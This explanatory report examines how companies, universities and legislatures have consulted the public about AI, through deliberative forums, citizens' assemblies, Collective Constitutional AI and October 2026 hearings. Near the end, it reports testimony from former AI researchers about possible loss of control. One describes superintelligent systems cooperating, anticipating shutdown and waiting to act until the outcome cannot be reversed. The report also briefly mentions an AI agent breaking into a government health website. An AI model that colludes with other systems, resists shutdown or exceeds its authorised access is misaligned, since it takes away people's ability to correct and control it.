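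Agreement among the German participants rose from 63.2 to 75.0 percent, while "do not know" answers fell from 14.1 to 2.7 percent. Disagreement barely changed, from 10.4 to 9.7 percent. Individuals may have switched in both directions, but the pattern looks more like undecided people forming an opinion than opponents changing their minds.

The full comparison covers 36 proposals in four countries, and 30 of the 144 results are statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about seven at the usual 5 percent threshold, so the forum probably did change some opinions. On most proposals, though, participants' opinions did not change detectably more than the control group's. Chang and colleagues reply that an opinion that survives exposure to the counterarguments is also worth knowing.

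Participants' views shifted most clearly on privacy. They turned against letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user, with the largest net drop in Brazil, at 1.15 points. At least 78 percent in each country favoured letting chatbots use past conversations if users knew about it and could see and delete their chat history.

It is less certain how well these results represent the four populations. Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative, and YouGov weighted the answers to match each country on traits such as age, sex and education. But fewer than one in ten of the people first surveyed took part to the end, and about 60 percent of the participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. Weighting on traits such as age cannot correct for any greater curiosity about AI among those who took part.

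The control group was not a perfect match either. Germany's largest net change was 1.01 points towards having chatbots rely mainly on national organisations for information. The German participants had started 0.7 points below the control group on that proposal, so part of the change may only have closed a gap that existed before the discussions.

### Sharing out time without a chair

Software moderates the small groups on Stanford's platform instead of a person. In ordinary Deliberative Polls, a trained moderator keeps order and stays neutral, and Gelauff and colleagues tried to build the same rules into the software. A room usually holds 8 to 15 people, who see one another on video with their microphones off. Anyone can click a button to ask for the floor. They get 45 seconds if nobody is speaking, and otherwise join a queue that everyone can see. A speaker who has more to say must go to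 the back of the queue. Participants can interrupt for 15 seconds if something is urgent, and the speaker's clock stops while they do.

The software also sends a private message to anyone who has not spoken for a while, typically three minutes, encouraging them to join in. A human chair would have to single them out in front of the others. The message may suggest an argument from the briefing that the group has neglected. If the whole room is silent for 20 seconds, the software prompts everyone.

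Participants decide by private vote when to move to the next item. More than half of those who respond, and at least two people, must agree. If a group keeps talking, the software moves it on once it has used 120 percent of the time allotted to the item. In the last 15 minutes, each person can propose a question for the experts. The group ranks and edits the questions and picks two.

AI has a limited role. It transcribes the conversation, tracks which arguments have come up and flags possible abuse to human supervisors, who decide whether to step in. Supervisors can watch a room without the participants seeing them.

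These rules work well against high-status participants who talk at length because nobody dares to interrupt them. They do less to restrain people who speak often, because the platform limits the length of each turn but not a person's total time, and a confident participant can rejoin the queue as many times as she likes. The developers tested a weighted queue that was slightly more equitable, but preferred the simple one because everybody could see how it worked.

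The 2023 forum also had little time for discussion. It scheduled 3.8 hours in small groups for 38 proposals, or six minutes each, and introductions and question-writing took up some of that. Six minutes is enough for eight full turns, so in most rooms some people could not have spoken on every proposal.

The October 2026 paper mainly describes the platform's design and makes no claim about how the platform compares with others. It cites two trials as evidence on moderation. In Finland, researchers randomly assigned people to meet with a human moderator, either in person or by video call, or to use the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. A trial in Nepal, which used sound without video, had mostly consistent results.

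Both studies were still under review, and the people citing them built the product. If the results hold, organisers can get similar opinion changes without hundreds of trained moderators. But similar changes do not prove that participants reasoned as well, or that shy people spoke as much.

Like Stanford's human moderators, the software does not correct false statements. It displays vetted information at the relevant point and leaves corrections to the participants and the expert panel. That is a reasonable way to stay neutral about how friendly a chatbot should be. But in a discussion of dangerous research, a mistaken claim about what a model can do might go uncorrected until the plenary session, or longer if no group chose to ask about it.

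### Six companies ask about agents

The November 2025 forum used the same platform and was about how AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf, should behave. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft wanted to know what people thought. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports 503 participants from the United States and India. The reviewers who checked the briefing for balance and accuracy included the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Collective Intelligence Project and academics from two Indian institutions. Some reviewers also sat on the expert panels.

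Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. They also wanted agents to ask people about their cultural norms instead of guessing. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

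Meta's own forum that month shows the value of consulting people in more than one country. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*, the 300 American participants preferred to let individuals decide how to use devices such as AI glasses, while the 250 Indian participants slightly preferred government rules for public places. Both groups strongly supported user control over when a device records.

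Nobody had asked participants in the agents forum whether companies should release AI agents before the companies began doing so, but participants could still influence the safeguards. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation that gathers public input on AI and advised the forum, acknowledged in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that companies were already deploying agents and so were in effect making the decisions.

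### OpenAI funds ten experiments

In 2023, OpenAI instead paid teams to try out ways of consulting the public, through a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. According to Landemore, who advised the programme, OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants. One of the ten projects was Recursive Public, run by the British think tank Chatham House, the Taiwanese civic technology group vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute.

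*Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes an international group of 528 people, an international youth group of 327 and a group of 212 in Taiwan. The organisers recruited through newsletters, social media and their own contacts, and did not try to get a representative sample. In the international group, 52 percent were from Britain, about 65 percent were men and 52 percent worked in or around AI.

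Most of the work took place on Polis, a website where people vote on short statements. Participants can agree, disagree or pass, and can submit statements of their own. The software groups people who vote alike. Nobody has to give a reason or respond to anyone else's, so Polis is closer to a poll whose participants write the questions than to deliberation. However, about 40 people in Taiwan also met face to face.

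The team first asked people to set an agenda for governing AI. At least 70 percent of voters agreed on 307 of the 389 statements. It then asked more narrowly whether a chatbot's answers on subjects such as women's rights should depend on the country or culture. In the youth group, only 2 of 51 statements reached 70 percent agreement. In Taiwan, 43 of 75 statements on a similar question did, so the drop in agreement depended on who was voting as well as on the subject. Devine and colleagues conclude that consensus on broad principles may break down over specific decisions, and they point to Anthropic's experiment as another sign of this.

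The statement "AI should respect human rights" would probably win a large majority in most countries. In the youth group, however, 74 people agreed and 195 disagreed that ChatGPT should follow a country's laws even if that country does not respect human rights. A developer who wants to turn public opinion into rules has to answer specific questions like this one, and either answer will displease many people.

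### From votes to a model's principles

Anthropic's experiment had the most direct effect, because the public's answers helped shape a working model. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI system should follow. Anthropic was already training its models on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. For the experiment, the company's list was replaced with one based on public votes, a method the two organizations called Collective Constitutional AI.

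Participants voted on statements in Polis and could add their own. The researchers looked for statements supported across groups that otherwise voted differently, merged near-duplicates and reworded the results as instructions. For example, the invented statement "AI should admit what it doesn't know" could become an instruction to prefer the answer in which the AI is more open about its uncertainty.

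The developers then use the list to train the model in two stages. First, the model writes an answer, criticises it using a principle from the list and revises it, and the developers train the model on the revised answers. Next, an AI system compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better. The developers train the model on these choices instead of ratings by human workers, so changing the list changes which answers the model learns to prefer.

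The researchers compared the model trained on the public's principles with a standard model trained on principles written inside the company. Landemore reports that the first model gave less biased answers in some areas. She considers this evidence that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate.

The result is encouraging, but a comparison of two models is only limited evidence. The lists differed in wording as well as in values, and a well-phrased instruction might reduce bias no matter who proposed it. The researchers also decided which statements were duplicates and how to rephrase the rest. Still, someone could trace a principle from the votes to the list and then test the resulting model, whereas the published record of Meta's forums ends with the survey results.

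### The questions companies left out

In all these programmes, the companies mainly asked participants how a product should behave. Meta's participants could say whether a chatbot should be allowed to flirt, and those at the agents forum could say when an agent should ask for permission. Neither forum published a question about whether a company should train a more capable model or let a model practise breaking into computer systems.

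One possible exception is Meta's November 2025 forum, whose topic Gelauff and colleagues list as "Frontier AI; AI wearables". The findings Stanford announced are about wearables, so they don't show what participants were asked about frontier AI or how they answered.

People raise larger issues when they can write the agenda. Participants in Recursive Public submitted statements about an arms race between states, the power of AI companies and the companies' duty to report on the safety of their models. They favoured a permanent global forum on AI regulation but rejected a world authority to supervise development. Half of the international group worked in or around AI, so this is weak evidence about the general public, but it suggests that the other forums were narrow because of their hosts.

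*Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the Deliberative Democracy Lab, warns that competition and profit may lead companies to overlook ethical problems that matter to ordinary people. A company's forum can correct for this only on subjects the company is willing to raise. In July 2026 the lab held an invitation-only symposium with industry on trust, AI literacy and the obstacles people face in adopting AI, according to its *Understanding AI Adoption* (2026). If the goal is adoption, public distrust looks like an obstacle even when it is justified.

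The forums were more than advertising. During the 2023 forum in Spain, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 65.8 to 74.6 percent, but the share who agreed that chatbots repeat the biases in their training data also rose, from 52.6 to 63.9 percent. The method can also be used without a company supplying the questions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, for example, describes a 2025 poll on Colorado's AI law.

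There is no sign that participants in any of these programmes saw confidential material. They had briefing papers, videos and expert panels. At Meta's 2025 forum they could also question a chatbot beforehand, and 56.5 percent of the American participants did. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), the chatbot contained only the briefing material and would not answer questions unrelated to it. It could have told participants how often the company's AI glasses had recorded people by mistake, for example, only if the briefing included that information.

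People don't need to see a chatbot's code to answer questions about taste and values, such as whether they want a warning before it uses their old conversations. It would be harder to brief them on a question about dangerous research. Reviewers can check that the briefing includes the arguments on both sides and presents them fairly, but if the company supplies the estimate of the danger, they would need to see the test results to check it. A few vetted readers could study the results for the participants, but only if the company accepted readers who might say they don't trust its estimate.

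### What the companies did with the answers

None of the forums could bind the company that hosted it. The Cambridge residents' board was also only advisory, but it reported to an elected council that had to vote in public. A company does not have to explain its decision to the participants or the public.

Meta's page on the agents forum summarises the findings and calls the event a possible blueprint for further collaboration, but does not mention any product the company changed. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the participants' views underlined the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which were already the company's priorities. She may well be right, but when participants agree with a company's existing priorities, outsiders cannot tell whether the forum influenced it. To show influence, a company would have to publish what it planned before the forum and what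 it did differently afterwards.

Recursive Public sent its results to OpenAI, but Devine and colleagues acknowledge that their pilot didn't end in a firm decision, which the Taiwanese parliament provides in vTaiwan's usual process. Devine and colleagues recommend that future exercises feed into specific decisions that matter to the participants. Landemore thinks OpenAI's programme fell far short of what the company's reach would allow.

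In its later work, the Collective Intelligence Project runs Weval, a set of tests that draws on public and specialist views of how models should answer. Its *Democracy and AI* says that in 2025 these tests influenced developers' model tuning, safety decisions and release plans. If so, public input has affected decisions closer to risky research than how a chatbot should talk to users. But this is the organisation's own assessment, and a developer would have to confirm which decision changed.

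Landemore is particularly critical of how Anthropic wrote the new constitution for Claude it published in January 2026, because the company had the best evidence that public input could work. She objects that a small team inside the company wrote it, consulting Claude and a few outside experts but not the model's tens of millions of users. In her view, Anthropic has proved the concept of public input but lacks the will to use it. She wants the company to open the next revision to the public as part of a larger plan for a global consultation.

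Anthropic has continued to consult its users on other topics. Landemore mentions a 2025 project in which an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, within a week, how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. Such interviews can show a company what people want, but each person talks alone with a machine and doesn't hear why someone else wants the opposite.

There is a fair argument for having a small team write a model's constitution. The document has to specify what the model should do when two good principles conflict, and Recursive Public found that agreement can collapse on such questions. A list of the most popular statements would leave those conflicts unresolved. Anthropic could still give the public a say by showing a draft to a representative panel, letting its members question the team and publishing a reply to each objection. Secrecy would not be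 an obstacle, because the company publishes the document anyway.

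## Citizens' assemblies and panels held independently of the companies

Universities, civic groups and governments have put questions about AI to their own panels of citizens. Over two weekends in November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland drew up a list of concerns and proposals. A month earlier, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab had brought Americans together to consider a Colorado law on AI. No AI company hosted either discussion, but no company was required to show the participants evidence.

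### From 7,000 addresses to 40 people

The EPFL AI Center, part of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), hosted the Swiss assembly. It worked with the University of Geneva and had Demoscan, a Swiss association that specialises in panels chosen by lot, design and run it. The final report, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026), describes the recruitment in detail.

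The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, balanced by age and sex. The organisers invited the people at these addresses to take a short online survey, and 734 answered. Of these, 177 said they were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers grouped the volunteers by age, sex, education and political position, and set a target for each group. They then held a lottery weighted to meet these targets. If too few people without a degree had volunteered, for example, each of them would have had a better chance of selection. When someone dropped out, the organisers drew a replacement in the same way.

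| Share of each group | Answered the survey (734) | Willing and available (177) | Took part (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a university-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Places themselves on the political right (8 to 10 on a scale of 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Lives in the canton of Vaud, where EPFL is | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The volunteers were better educated and less right-wing than the other people who answered. The lottery more than corrected the difference in education but only partly corrected the difference in politics. The group was also so small that one or two people could noticeably change the percentages, since the 8.1 percent on the right were three participants.

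A lottery can balance only the traits organisers have measured, and only among people who volunteer. Here, someone volunteered at 2.5 percent of the addresses. The organisers suspect the technical subject put off people who felt they knew little about AI. Of those who answered the survey, 87 percent had already used an AI tool.

### Four days at EPFL

On the first day, Marcel Salathé, co-director of the EPFL AI Center, explained how AI developed, how it works, and what data, computing power and energy it needs. Two members of the Swiss parliament, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens, then discussed regulation and data security with the participants. On the second day, Salathé and Olga Baranova of the Swiss association CH++ spoke and took questions. Small groups then wrote down the issues they considered most important, and a preference vote in the full assembly narrowed these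 to eight clusters.

When the participants returned two weeks later, they reduced the eight issues to five by merging some and no longer treating one as a separate theme. Five working groups each took one issue and set objectives for it. On the last day, the participants turned the objectives into proposals. The full assembly debated the drafts, voted where it had to choose between them, and edited the wording together on a large screen.

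The assembly asked for a federal office to define and carry out a national AI strategy. It also proposed taxing providers whose AI causes lasting job losses and having an independent body audit whether AI users and providers follow ethical rules. The report mentions 20 proposals, but its final list contains 19.

The report doesn't give the majority a proposal needed or the number of votes each received, so readers can't tell which proposals were popular and which divided participants. The only measure of support is for the document as a whole. In a questionnaire at the end, 39 participants rated their satisfaction with it at an average of 10.4 out of 11.

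A shorter American event published the level of support for at least one of its recommendations. KSL's *Utahns speak their minds on AI policy* (2026) describes a pilot assembly of 40 residents that Mormon Women for Ethical Government, a civic group, helped to plan in September 2026. The assembly made ten recommendations, and 95 percent of those present supported one for an online hub listing AI policies, proposed projects and upcoming votes.

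No public authority had commissioned the Swiss assembly, so none was obliged to respond. The organisers offered the proposals as material for academic and political debate. In EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, Salathé says he hopes to extend the process to all of Switzerland's language regions. The Utah organisers planned to take the recommendations to elected officials and invite the participants to join them as advocates. That may get more attention from politicians, but the participants would then be lobbying for conclusions they had already reached.

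### A host that does AI research

EPFL does AI research itself and needs public money for it. In one of its proposals, the assembly asks the government for lasting funding for AI research and development, and names EPFL first among the possible recipients.

In the survey before the assembly, 57 percent of respondents trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, while 10 percent trusted technology companies. Many participants probably arrived in favour of public research, so their support for it does not prove that the host steered them.

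EPFL's main safeguard was to have Demoscan run the discussions. The organisers also made neutrality a principle for choosing and presenting the content, and asked participants afterwards whether they had kept to it. Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and gave Demoscan and the University of Geneva 9.4. However, participants can notice a slanted tone more easily than a missing topic.

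The host was also not fully separate from the process. Salathé, the first organiser listed, gave the introductory lecture that every later discussion built on. Nenad Stojanović is a professor at the University of Geneva and a co-founder of Demoscan, so the academic partner and the facilitators were not fully independent of each other. The report does not identify who chose the speakers.

Participants said they viewed AI more favourably at the end than at the beginning, and the change was statistically significant. There was no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from the lectures. EPFL could have answered most of these doubts by letting known critics of AI research choose half the speakers.

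### Stanford's deliberation on the Colorado law

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab used control groups in its October 2025 Deliberative Poll. It compared 202 participants from across the United States with 273 nonparticipants, and 52 participants from Colorado with 67 nonparticipants. The participants considered proposals from a 2024 Colorado law that had not yet taken effect. According to the lab, their discussions covered AI in the workplace, healthcare and housing, consumer rights, and the legal duties of companies that build or use predictive algorithms.

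The law concerned systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination and report any they discovered to the state's attorney general within 90 days, as Colorado Politics' *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law* (2026) explains. An ordinary poll reveals little about how the public would assign such detailed responsibilities. KUNC's *Majority of Coloradans dislike AI, new survey finds* (2026), for example, reports that two-thirds of nearly 1,400 registered voters had an unfavourable opinion of AI, but a legislator could not tell from that whether voters would hold the developer or the employer liable for a biased hiring tool.

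The lab's summary page gives the design and topics but no figures for changes of opinion. The size of the groups limits what the poll could detect. If deliberation had no effect and half of every group supported a proposal, chance could still produce a gap of up to about 18 percentage points between the final answers of the Colorado participants and their control group, at the usual 95 percent level. For the national groups, the gap could be up to about 9 points. In Meta's 2023 forum, German support for predictable chatbots rose by 12 points. A gap of that size would be distinguishable from chance in the national sample but not in the Colorado one. Comparing each person's answers before and after deliberation can narrow these margins if most people's opinions are fairly stable.

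Colorado's legislature replaced the law in 2026 with a narrower one. It grew out of a working group convened by Governor Jared Polis, after two years of talks among investors, small firms, technology advocates, consumer groups, schools and hospitals. Colorado Politics' *Survey* (2026) reports that consumers kept protections including the right to correct wrong data and to ask for human review of a harmful decision. But the new law no longer imposes a separate duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and relies on existing discrimination law instead, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

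Representatives of organised interests therefore settled the terms by bargaining. A Deliberative Poll can show them which compromises informed citizens would accept, but a university lab cannot make them pay attention.

### Payment, facilitators and small groups

People chosen by lottery for an assembly differ in education, income and experience of speaking in meetings. Organisers try to reduce the advantages these differences give some members.

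Payment affects who can afford to come. At a four-day assembly, a shift worker may lose wages and a parent may have to pay for childcare, while a salaried professional gives up only free time. A flat fee matters most to the people with the least money. The Swiss report mentions no fee. It describes most participants as employed people who vote regularly and have enough income or more than enough. Payment might have brought in more people who struggle to cover their expenses, although it would not have made them more confident once they arrived.

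Facilitators manage the discussion itself. On the first morning in Switzerland, the participants wrote their own rules, which included active listening and a fair balance of speaking time. A facilitator who interrupts a talkative person can then cite a rule that person helped write. The second day began with a "power walk", an exercise meant to make participants aware that they were moral equals and that some of them might talk much more than others.

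Splitting an assembly of 40 into five groups of about eight makes it easier for members to speak. But each group works on a different issue, so one forceful member can shape all the proposals on that issue. Debate in the full assembly is a check on this, but the other 32 members have spent less time on the issue and may defer to the group that drafted the text.

*Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, by the British think tank Demos, describes an online panel on social care with 41 randomly selected residents of Camden, in London. Part of the discussion was audio-only, which the organisers thought might make people more comfortable speaking. The audio format did not seem to be what encouraged them to speak, and several would have preferred to see one another.

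Letting citizens question experts temporarily reverses the usual order of rank. The method of asking matters because confident people raise their hands first. In a Deliberative Poll, each small group agrees on its questions, so a shy member's question can reach the panel through someone else. Citizens also need a reason to doubt what they hear, as the Cambridge board had when scientists contradicted one another. The speakers named in the Swiss report include no frontier model developer and nobody campaigning to stop such research.

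Some organisers mix citizens with professionals instead. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day meeting of 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. Citizens could talk directly to the officials who run public services, but they also had to argue with people who discuss policy as part of their jobs. The meeting's report recommends a permanent British assembly on AI, with members of the public chosen at random.

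### Whether confident people still dominate

The political scientist Lynn Sanders doubted that good procedure could solve this problem. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), she argued that the demand for calm, reasoned discussion favours people who already talk that way, who in the United States tend to be white, male and well off. She drew on research into juries, where such people talked more and were more likely to become foreman. She also argued that listeners may discount a good argument because of who makes it, which is a harder problem. She wanted more room for testimony, where people describe their own lives without having to present their case as being in everyone's interest.

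Facilitators can address the complaint about speaking time by inviting quiet people to talk, but they can do much less about whom the others believe. If a cleaner and a lawyer each speak for two minutes and everyone remembers only what the lawyer said, the discussion was unfair despite the equal time.

There is some evidence that reasons matter in deliberation. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) compared what people said in deliberations with how their groups' opinions changed. It found that groups tended to move towards positions that members had supported aloud, and that the link was stronger when speakers justified their support well. New arguments had no such advantage over familiar ones. If people simply followed whoever sounded sure, the quality of the justification should not have mattered so much.

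Sanders could accept this finding and keep her objection. People learn to give well-developed justifications at school and in professional jobs, so a group that rewards this skill may still reward the privileged. The result is also a correlation, and members may speak up for a position because the group is already moving towards it.

Another approach is to have people reflect on an issue before they discuss it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants first reflected on a policy with an AI system. Their opinions moved about as much overall as the control group's (0.73 points compared with 0.79), but more of the change came before the group met, and the discussion moved them slightly less. The difference was small (d = −0.15) and only just significant (p = 0.044). People who have worked out their own view may find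 it easier to resist a dominant speaker. The paper acknowledges, though, that the AI may have steered participants, in which case its undue influence could have replaced that of a dominant speaker.

Neither study tests Sanders's claim directly. Researchers could do so by recording whether groups move towards the opinions their better-educated members held at the start, or by having speakers of different apparent status make the same argument to different groups. The Swiss participants gave their assembly 10.1 out of 11 for respect, which suggests that few felt mistreated but doesn't show whose arguments ended up in the proposals.

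### Did any panel consider dangerous research?

The Swiss assembly had the freedom to do so, and 63 percent of those surveyed in the region were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. When asked to choose up to two priorities for Swiss policy, 40 percent included preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI. The assembly's participants wrote in their preamble that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics", and they wanted limits on the decisions that AI systems can take alone. But none of their five issues was about whether some research should stop or wait. In their proposals on research, they asked for more of it, including work on social and ethical questions.

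The briefing may partly explain this. The topics listed for Salathé's introduction did not include dangerous-capability tests or AI systems that help build their successors. The participants also wrote for a Swiss audience. They addressed about half of their proposals to society at large and the rest to policymakers. Swiss policymakers can change copyright law and unemployment insurance but have little control over a laboratory in California.

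Other panels have a similar emphasis. During Belgium's presidency of the EU Council in 2024, a citizens' panel wrote a report on AI in Europe, the Belgian Presidency's *Une vision citoyenne sur l'intelligence artificielle au sein de l'Union européenne*. Its chapter on scientific research and innovation is subtitled "unequalled opportunities" (in French). The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that a panel of about 150 randomly selected Europeans made 23 recommendations to the European Commission. AI was one of many subjects connected with democracy that they discussed, including media literacy and safe social media.

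One participant in the Utah assembly objected to the speed of development and complained of feeling rushed, as if in a "race against China", but the assembly's ten recommendations were about education, public engagement, accountability and oversight. The Cambridge board of 1976 therefore remains the closest example of residents judging whether a particular kind of experiment should go ahead.

The format allows a panel to take up such a question. An organiser could ask 40 people whether a laboratory should be allowed to let a model practise breaking into computer networks, and what the laboratory must do first. But to judge whether one company's precautions were good enough, the panel members would need to see how those precautions had performed, and the company might have good reasons not to publish that.

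### What secret evidence would change

An assembly usually earns trust by working in the open. Outsiders can read the briefing material, observers can watch the sessions, and the final report gives reasons that anybody can check. The Swiss participants agreed to keep their small-group discussions confidential, which protected speakers from being quoted, but the evidence was public.

American federal grand juries are a precedent for legally binding ordinary people to secrecy without making them officials. Between 16 and 23 citizens hear evidence in private to decide whether a prosecutor may bring charges. They swear an oath, and the law forbids them to reveal what happened in the proceedings. But grand jurors usually hear only the prosecutor's side. A panel that heard secret evidence only from the laboratory would have the same weakness, and outsiders could not point out what was missing.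 The panel would need to include someone with access to the same files whose job is to argue against the company.

Criminal trials offer a possible model for handling material that is too sensitive to show citizens directly. Under the American Classified Information Procedures Act, a judge who has seen a secret document can let the government replace it with a summary, but only if the defendant can still make substantially the same defence. Citizens could likewise receive a summary of a hazardous test result once a referee independent of the company had read the original and confirmed that the summary would support the same arguments on both sides.

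The risk of a leak also grows with the number of people who see the original. Suppose each reader has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, independently of the others. With 40 readers, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 percent. With five readers, it is about 5 percent. The 1 percent figure is invented, but the comparison is a reason to show an information hazard to a few members and give the rest a summary. The assembly could choose the five by lot from its members, which would stop the company from picking sympathetic readers.

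Security checks would make a panel chosen by lottery less representative. People with relatives abroad, debts or a criminal record might fail them, and people who distrust the police might refuse them. Organisers could publish how many volunteers they lost at this stage and from which groups, as the Swiss organisers did for people who could not spare four days.

Training and vetting would also take time. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would choose the written principles for AI models that the federal government buys. Members would have a three-month briefing and then serve for two years. A term that long would justify vetting them and give them time to learn when an expert is avoiding a question. Members would also need to be paid, because few people could otherwise leave their jobs for two years.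 In Frazier's plan, experts from government and industry would compile the training material. If the council also dealt with secret test results, critics of the industry should help compile the training material too.

The arrangements for observers and reports would have to change less. A few observers, some of them chosen by the company's critics, could take the same oath as the members. The panel could publish its report but keep an annex secret, and state in the public part which conclusions depended on the annex and how many members supported each. If the secret evidence had changed the panel's mind, readers would at least know that, and in which direction.

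A public vote after the assembly would be harder to combine with secrecy. Lukensmeyer (2026) describes a randomly selected assembly in Fort Collins, Colorado, whose recommendations voters then approved, which she calls a first in American history. Those voters could look at the evidence and decide whether the assembly had judged well. If a panel on AI research had relied on secret test results, voters would have to decide whether to trust members who had seen the results but could not discuss them.

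## Public hearings on AI risk in New York and Australia, October 2026

An elected legislature may be able to demand test results that a citizens' panel can only request from an AI company. On October 5, 2026, the New York City Council questioned four companies about the dangers of AI. The next day in Sydney, a committee of the Australian parliament questioned OpenAI about an AI agent that had broken into a government health website. The public could follow both hearings.

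### Powers that other hosts lack

New York's city charter lets the council summon witnesses, examine them under oath and demand documents. A witness who lies under oath commits a crime. If somebody ignores a subpoena, the council has to ask a court to enforce it. Australian parliamentary committees can also order people to attend and hand over documents. Their witnesses usually don't take an oath, but parliament can punish false evidence as contempt. These powers are weaker across borders. For example, an Australian committee has no practical way to compel an executive who stays in California.

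Australia's Parliamentary Privileges Act of 1987 bars anyone from suing a witness over what she tells a committee and makes it an offence to punish her for giving evidence. An AI company therefore could not enforce a non-disclosure agreement against an employee who described its safety failures to a committee. Employees at The Curve did not have this protection and could rely only on their colleagues' discretion.

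Legislators can also hear evidence in private. The Australian act makes it an offence to reveal such evidence without permission, although the committee may later publish it. New York's Open Meetings Law allows a council to exclude the public from discussion that would endanger public safety. If each person had a 1 percent chance of leaking, as in the citizens' panel example, the chance of a leak would be about 40 percent for New York's 51 council members and 11 percent for the Australian committee's 12 members.

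### New York calls five companies

The council rarely convenes all its members as a single committee but did so for this hearing, according to World Journal's *紐約AI聽證會 吹哨者警告 企業軍備競賽 正把人類推向未知*. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, argued that companies willing to talk about the threats from their technology could come to City Hall and answer to 8.5 million people. *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026) reported before the hearing that the council had called Sam Altman of OpenAI and other heads of AI companies. None of them came.

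Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI sent Morgan Dwyer, Google sent Alice Friend and Meta sent Shane Cahill, all of whom worked on policy. A legislature that lets companies choose their own witnesses may get people who are better at explaining a company's position than its experiments.

In late September, Meta agreed to attend. Menin said the other three agreed only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). City & State's *Where are the subpoenas Julie Menin touted?* (2026) reported in August that she had not issued a subpoena in her first eight months as speaker.

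Elon Musk's SpaceXAI did receive a subpoena. CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* reports that the company replied in a letter that it wanted to work with the city but would not attend, and that the city began legal action. The threat of a subpoena was enough to bring in companies that wanted to look cooperative, but a subpoena could not force an unwilling company to testify by the day of the hearing.

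The council said this was the first time any legislature had called the major AI companies to testify publicly under oath about risk and safety. New York may have been the first to get several leading companies to testify together on this subject, but legislators had already heard from both developers and dissenting insiders. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) records a US Senate hearing with former employees of OpenAI and Google, at which the chairman recalled that Altman had once sat in the same seats.

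### What the former researchers said

Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic the month before, told the council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path, and that the result could be human extinction. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. He thought many superintelligent systems might work together, foresee attempts to shut them down, and wait to act until nobody could reverse the outcome. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, asked the industry to be more open and to slow the development of its leading models.

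Menin asked how the city should weigh safety against competition with China. Turner answered that the United States was building its own adversary, because AI systems with goals unlike ours would be everyone's enemy. His answer challenges the assumption that slowing down makes a country less safe, but it doesn't settle what to do if China carries on while American companies slow down, which also worried participants at The Curve.

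Coxon's account of his daily work was easier to check than any of these forecasts. He said that AI now wrote most of the code, and that developers often read the system's summary instead of the code itself. In his last job, he said, he had to some extent been automating his own work. In the scenario discussed at The Curve that weekend, people relied on summaries of experiments in a similar way in 2027.

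The oath is more useful for the kind of statement that can be checked. Anthropic could confirm or deny under oath that its engineers seldom read the code they approve, and the council could ask for records. But when Turner gives a figure of one in three, the oath can only assure the council that he believes it.

Ordinary New Yorkers had a smaller role. citymeetings.nyc's *introduction of participants and testimony invitation* (2024), a record of an earlier hearing, shows the usual procedure. Officials testify under oath and answer council members' questions, and then a second panel testifies. Members of the public normally speak after the invited panels, for two or three minutes each, and may send written testimony for up to 72 hours after the hearing. On October 5 the room was packed and protesters gathered in the park outside, but news coverage focused on the researchers and the companies.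 It is not clear how many residents testified.

### A demand for a number

The best-known exchange of the day shows why hearings often fail as deliberation. Menin asked each company to quantify the risk of a catastrophe in the worst case. Dwyer said she did not know, and did not think it mattered whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 percent, because none was remotely acceptable. She said OpenAI should not train a model without an extremely strong case that people could keep it under control. Menin called this "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Dwyer repeated that the percentage didn't matter and that OpenAI was committed to safety.

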